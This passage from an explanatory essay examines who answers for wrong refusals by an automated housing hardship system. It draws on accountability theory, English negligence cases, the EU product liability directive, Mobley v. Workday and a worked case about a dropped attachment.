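One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for events they no longer control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian but is still to blame because they chose to drive drunk. This reply works only if the earlier choice was wrong, and installing the hardship system may have been reasonable.

In reply, Porter separates whether a harm is attributable to somebody, so that others may judge that person for it, from whether the person deserves blame. She argues that even without an earlier fault, a harm is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate the task to the system, including those who designed, limited and approved it for that purpose and those who put it to use. They chose to hand the task over, so they remain answerable for the result even though they gave up control of the details.

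Porter holds that these people are to blame only if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or had a purpose that did not justify imposing it. Suppose the department installed the system to save money, knowing that it would wrongly refuse more tenants than officers had. On Porter's account, the managers would probably be to blame for the extra refusals. If they installed it to give tenants faster and more accurate decisions, a wrong refusal might be attributable to them without being anyone's fault. A gap therefore remains, because nobody may deserve blame for some harms, but it is smaller because the tenant knows who owes her an answer.

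Nissenbaum goes further in separating accountability from blame. She holds that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artifact did without being responsible for it, as Lechterman explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021). Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders suggest that an AI system can be accountable too, because people can modify or delete it. Deleting the hardship model might protect the next tenant, but it would not give Ms Reed an explanation or any money.

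Accountability works only if the people involved agree on its terms. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and sometimes impose sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* identifies four terms to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and in what circumstances. The department could require the head of service to explain every confirmed wrong refusal to the tenant and the council's audit committee within 20 working days.

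Reporting to the committee and reporting to tenants both matter. Lechterman cites research by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that found the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and much less so to the people its decisions affect. The department could repeat this pattern if it sent the committee excellent quarterly reports but never told tenants when it found mistakes in their cases.

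### Foreseeing the rate but not the case

The department arguably did foresee the harm in one important sense. It expected about 40 serious failures among its 40,000 decisions, although it could not know which decisions they would be. If the failure rate stays the same and the failures are independent, next year's number will probably be between 28 and 53, and the chance of none is practically zero.

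The random review could only estimate that the true average was between about 5 and 145 failures a year. Even at the low end, the department knows that it will probably harm several people a year, so it cannot treat each failure as a complete surprise.

Because the department can foresee wrong refusals, it has a duty to prepare for them. It chose to run a system that benefits most tenants at the expense of a few, who had no say. It should therefore have a way to find wrong refusals, people to correct them, and money to compensate the tenants. If a wrong refusal costs a tenant £1,000 on average, on top of the missing payment, compensating 40 tenants a year would cost £40,000, or £1 per request. Compensating 145 would cost about £3.60 per request. If the system saves £5 of officer time per request, the savings would cover either amount.

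Being able to predict how often a system will fail does not settle who is to blame when it does. A highways authority that opens a busy road can forecast how many people will die on it, but most people would not blame the authority for each death. They would ask whether the road was worth building and whether the authority had left out a reasonable precaution, such as a crossing near the school. The department likewise has to show that the system was worth using and that the department did not ignore an easy way to reduce failures.

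Suppose the organisation ignored a precaution that would have cost £2,000 a year. It could have run every request twice and sent conflicting decisions to an officer, which would have cut serious failures from 40 to 25. The managers are then to blame for allowing 15 avoidable failures. But they may be unable to tell a particular tenant whether the failure in her case was one of them. With no other information, the chance that it was is 15 in 40, or 37.5%.

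The decision record can sometimes help estimate whether a second run would have prevented a particular harm. If every replay of a tenant's file produces a refusal, a second run would almost certainly have refused her too, so the precaution would not have helped. If half of the replays produce a grant, a second run would have had about an even chance of catching the mistake. The department may be clearly at fault for its policy and still not know whether that fault harmed this tenant.

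The forecast also covers only kinds of failure that somebody has recognised. Suppose a debt charity gives tenants a template letter whose footer reads "This is not an application for credit". The system takes this to mean that they are not applying for anything, and refuses them all. Nobody had thought of this failure, so no reviewer had counted it. The department could foresee that some new kind of failure might occur, but it could not soundly estimate how many tenants it would affect or set aside a precise sum.

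The department could still limit the damage, for example with the daily cap on refusals and with insurance. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, warned in its 2025 discussion paper on AI that legal uncertainty can make suitable insurance hard to obtain. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its concern that people may be left without help if no insurance covers the harm. Whether anyone deserves blame for the template refusals probably depends more on how quickly the department reacted than on its failure to foresee them.

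### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the event. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish warned that a human operator who had little control over an automated system's failure can similarly absorb the blame for it, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

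In the housing department, the person closest to the outcome is the officer who confirmed the decision to refuse Mr Pratt. Her name is on the record, but the summary on her screen didn't mention that his partner had left. On Porter's account, responsibility for the refusal lies mainly with the people who chose to delegate the decision, and the officer was not one of them.

This does not excuse her in every case. If she had Mr Pratt's full letter in front of her and enough time to read it, and pressed "confirm" without opening it, she failed in her own duty. The department can check whether other officers would have done the same by giving the same file and screen to ten of them as a planted failure. If eight of them also confirm the refusal, disciplining her would do little for the next tenant, and the department should change the screen or the workload. It should also promise in writing,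 before launch, not to punish officers who followed the procedure. Otherwise they will have a reason to hide their mistakes.

### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Courts have long had to decide how much a person must foresee to be liable. In English law, a person suing for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of damage.

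How much care is reasonable depends partly on how likely the harm is. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had gone that far only a handful of times in about 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because such an injury, though foreseeable, was very unlikely. A department that expects 40 serious failures a year could not easily use this argument.

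A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion, which burned a boy. The defendant was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By contrast, in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the defendant spilled oil in Sydney Harbour and was not liable for the fire that followed, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water.

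In the template letters example, *Hughes* suggests that the department could not escape liability just because the footer caused the refusals in a surprising way, since wrongful refusals are a foreseeable kind of harm. A claimant would still have to show that the department had been careless, and the department might have taken every reasonable precaution.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement in July 2026 on how these principles apply to AI. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot cover harm from AI failures. The statement nevertheless lists an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs among the features of AI that create legal uncertainty, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

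The taskforce's view of developers resembles the distinction between rates and cases. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely and hard to detect. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

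The statement also shows that the law treats software differently from staff. If an officer carelessly refuses a tenant, the council can be liable for her mistake even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires a person who is liable in the first place. An AI system is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does. Mishcon de Reya notes an exception for "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes harm that the organisation had a duty to prevent, even if it used the AI carefully.

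Causation can also defeat a claim. A claimant normally has to show that she would probably have avoided the harm if the defendant had taken proper care. A tenant cannot show this if a second run would have had only a 37.5% chance of saving her. When several careless parties each contributed to one harm, courts sometimes accept instead that a defendant "materially contributed" to it, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from this approach. This might help a tenant who was refused because of mistakes by both the provider and the department, but not one who cannot tell whether a missing precaution affected her.

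A refused hardship payment is a purely financial loss. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, which discusses the draft statement, notes that negligence does not normally cover such losses without a "special relationship" between the parties. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out that the statement also leaves out the use of AI by public authorities. A tenant would probably do better to appeal, complain to an ombudsman or seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully.

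### Strict liability for defective software

Under strict liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless or foresaw the harm. This avoids most of the argument about what the provider could have known, and it puts the cost on the business that sells the product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, including AI. It covers products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

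A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it concerns how people will use the product rather than whether the provider could have predicted a particular accident.

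The directive also helps claimants who cannot see inside a system. Once a claimant has made her case plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
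3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A language model with billions of parameters seems likely to be complex enough. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is unclear whether a provider that routinely deleted its logs before the claim would face the first presumption.

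Providers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The standard is objective, so a provider cannot rely on its own ignorance. It probably could not rely on the system's unpredictability either. A test of 3,000 cases might well have shown that the system fails one patient in 500, even though nobody could have known which patient it would fail or when. The defence seems more plausible for a kind of failure that no known test would have revealed. Member states can keep existing laws that deny providers this defence, and can introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

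A provider also cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it on the grounds that someone else contributed to the damage. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A housing department that fine-tuned an open model to decide hardship requests might be in that position.

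Even so, the directive would do little for most people who receive a wrong refusal. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026) confirms. If a department in Dublin wrongly refused Ms Reed €2,100, she could not claim the money from the provider under this law.

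She might have a claim if the refusal led to her eviction and a doctor then diagnosed her with depression. Her illness would count as covered damage, and she could also claim resulting losses such as missed wages. She would still have to persuade a court that a wrong decision about money made the software unsafe, and that the decision caused her illness. She could not recover the missing payment itself unless another law covered it.

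The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped with losses of this kind. It dealt with claims based on fault, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so people whose losses fall outside the product rules have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

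The UK may follow the EU in applying strict product liability to software and AI systems. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 already imposes strict liability for products, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals from October 2026 to extend it. They include a rebuttable presumption of defect, a mechanism for sharing risk where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, and compensation for psychiatric harm and lost data. The existing defences would remain, with some updates. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Nothing in the summary of its proposals suggests that a refused payment would count as damage.

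### Whether the provider answers too: *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law can cover decisions that product law does not, and an American case is testing whether it applies to the company that supplied the tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

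The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to proceed in July 2024. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that an agent can itself be liable as an employer when employers delegate to it functions they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

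Judge Lin relied partly on the difference between applying rules and exercising judgement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes her earlier finding that, on Mobley's account, the software was not applying employers' criteria "in a rote way" but participating in the decision. On this reasoning, a provider whose model weighs up applicants' whole careers may be held responsible for how it does so, and has a weaker defence than one whose program only checks whether they hold a driving licence.

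The 2025 order allowed people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim as a group. Workday had objected that each employer used its tools differently. Judge Lin replied that the applicants had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them, and that common evidence could prove its effect on older people. At this first stage, the applicants needed only plausible allegations. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

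In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law proceed for applicants from other states. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants had alleged that the scoring and rejection decisions came from Workday's California operations. A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the claims are false, that customers keep full control of hiring, and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

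The dispute over differences between employers resumed on 10 November 2026, when Workday opposed the applicants' request to represent wider groups and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises both filings, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000 people.

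Suppose 100 employers use the same tool, receive equal numbers of applications, and each interview 20% of their younger applicants. At 60 of the employers, the tool's settings cut the interview rate for older applicants to 10%, while at the other 40 it stays at 20%. Overall, 14% of older applicants get an interview, which is 0.7 times the younger group's rate and below the four-fifths threshold. The tool has harmed older applicants as a group, but those who applied only to the other 40 employers were not harmed.

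In 2025, Judge Lin held that such differences do not defeat the initial case if statistics can prove the overall effect of a single policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. She will now examine the evidence more strictly. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If Workday is right, that is a serious weakness.

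Another of Workday's points is less persuasive because most job applications fail anyway. Workday says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But if a tool cut someone's chance of an interview from 20% to 10%, most of their applications would end in rejection or silence with or without it.

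Paired tests could provide better evidence. An auditor could run 400 pairs of résumés, differing only in the dates that reveal age, under 20 customers' settings. If the older version did worse under all 20, the differences in settings would matter little to whether the tool disadvantages older people. If it did worse under only three, the applicants would have much less in common. The parties are due to argue both motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

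### Blaming the AI as a defence

Some US states no longer let defendants avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable, dispute causation, or show that somebody else was at fault.

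Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. Its SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to the trade-press report *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). For example, an employer could not answer such a claim by saying that its software had rejected the applicant.

Neither law specifies how a court should divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer. Workday, for example, says that its customers made the decisions, and these laws would not prevent that argument. Organisations that want a clear division have to agree on it themselves.

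### Tracing one refused request

Ms Reed's refusal shows what such an agreement has to cover. Suppose the provider's logs eventually show what happened to her employer's letter. In March the auditor tested the system and found nothing wrong with its handling of attachments. In May the provider updated its upload software without telling the department, and the software began to drop everything after the tenth page of a file. The letter was on page 12 of the file Ms Reed sent in June, so the model never received it. The model refused her, and an officer confirmed the refusal.

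Ms Reed borrowed £2,100 to clear her arrears and paid £380 in interest before she won her appeal in October. The Monday checks had missed the fault because only four of the 200 fixed files were longer than ten pages, and the decisions in those four did not depend on the last pages.

| Party | What it owed before the refusal | What went wrong | What it owes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | A test of the update on long files, and notice of the change | It did neither | A repair, its logs, and a share of the cost |
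| Department | A complete record, a working appeal and money for compensation | It recorded how many attachments there were but not their text | The payment, the interest, an explanation, and a search for other tenants |
| Officer | A careful reading of the file she had | Her screen showed only the first ten pages | An honest account of what she saw |
| Auditor | Competent tests, and a clear statement of when the results would expire | The report said they would expire if the model or instructions changed, but did not mention the upload software | A corrected report, and new tests with long files |

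Nobody foresaw that Ms Reed would be refused, but the provider could easily have foreseen that some tenants send more than ten pages and that the last pages might matter. The provider is therefore to blame for an ordinary lack of care. The department's incomplete record delayed the explanation but did not cause the refusal. The officer could have caught the mistake only if her screen had shown that pages were missing. The auditor could not have found the fault in March because it did not yet exist.

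If the provider had tested the update on thousands of long files and the fault had appeared only with one rare type of scanner, the provider might deserve no blame. Ms Reed would still have lost the same amount. The department should compensate her either way, because it chose to use the system and expected some wrong refusals.

Ms Reed was not certain to receive the money, because the panel would have accepted either a grant or a referral. But the system grants the payment in nine out of ten runs on her complete file, so a grant was by far the most likely result. Under its second rule, the department pays only the arrears on the rent account, which are now zero because she borrowed to clear them. The department therefore needs an exception for corrected decisions that uses the balance on the original date. It pays her £2,480, which is the £2,100 plus her interest.

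Next the department looks for other tenants who were wrongly refused. It counts the pages in the file behind each refusal since the update and finds 50 files with more than ten pages. Officers reopen those cases and find six more wrong refusals, none of which the tenants had appealed.

The department would have owed the £2,100 anyway, so the loss it can fairly pass on to the provider is the £380, along with similar losses for the other six. Whether it can do so depends on the contract. Pinsent Masons' article on the draft statement describes how warranties and indemnities can pass losses up a supply chain. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the software sends the model every page. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. Apart from access to logs and records, the contract should have fixed these duties:

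1. The provider gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or the software that handles files, and tests the change on files that the department has chosen.
2. With every decision, the provider reports how many pages the model received, so that the department's software can stop the decision if any are missing.
3. The provider covers tenants' losses from its own changes and faults, and the department covers losses from its instructions.
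4. If nobody can establish the cause because a record is missing, the party that should have kept the record pays. If both failed to keep one, they share the cost equally.
5. The provider carries insurance for these losses, in case it cannot pay them itself.

The fourth term gives both sides a reason to keep good records, much as the EU directive does by presuming a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. If the provider had deleted its logs, nobody could have shown whether the model received Ms Reed's letter, because the department had not stored the text. The provider and the department would then have paid £190 each towards her interest.

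The parties must also agree on a limit to the provider's liability. Suppose the annual fee is £60,000 and the provider offers to cover losses up to that amount. At £1,000 each, the usual 40 failures would cost £40,000, so the limit would cover them even if the provider had caused them all. But a single bad update that harmed 300 tenants would cost £300,000, and the department would have to pay the other £240,000. The department should base the limit on a bad year it can describe rather than on the fee.

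Ms Reed did not sign this contract, so its terms should not delay her money. The department pays her first and recovers its share from the provider later. It also writes to her to explain that the system never received her employer's letter and to say who was responsible for the fault.

A small council may not be able to get such terms. In TechTarget's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, the employment lawyer Paul Lopez says that employers need indemnities from software suppliers, but that smaller customers may lack the bargaining power to get them. In that case, he might advise against buying the product. Several councils could negotiate together. If the provider still refused to cover its own faults, the department would have to add the cost of those faults to the system's price before deciding whether to use it.
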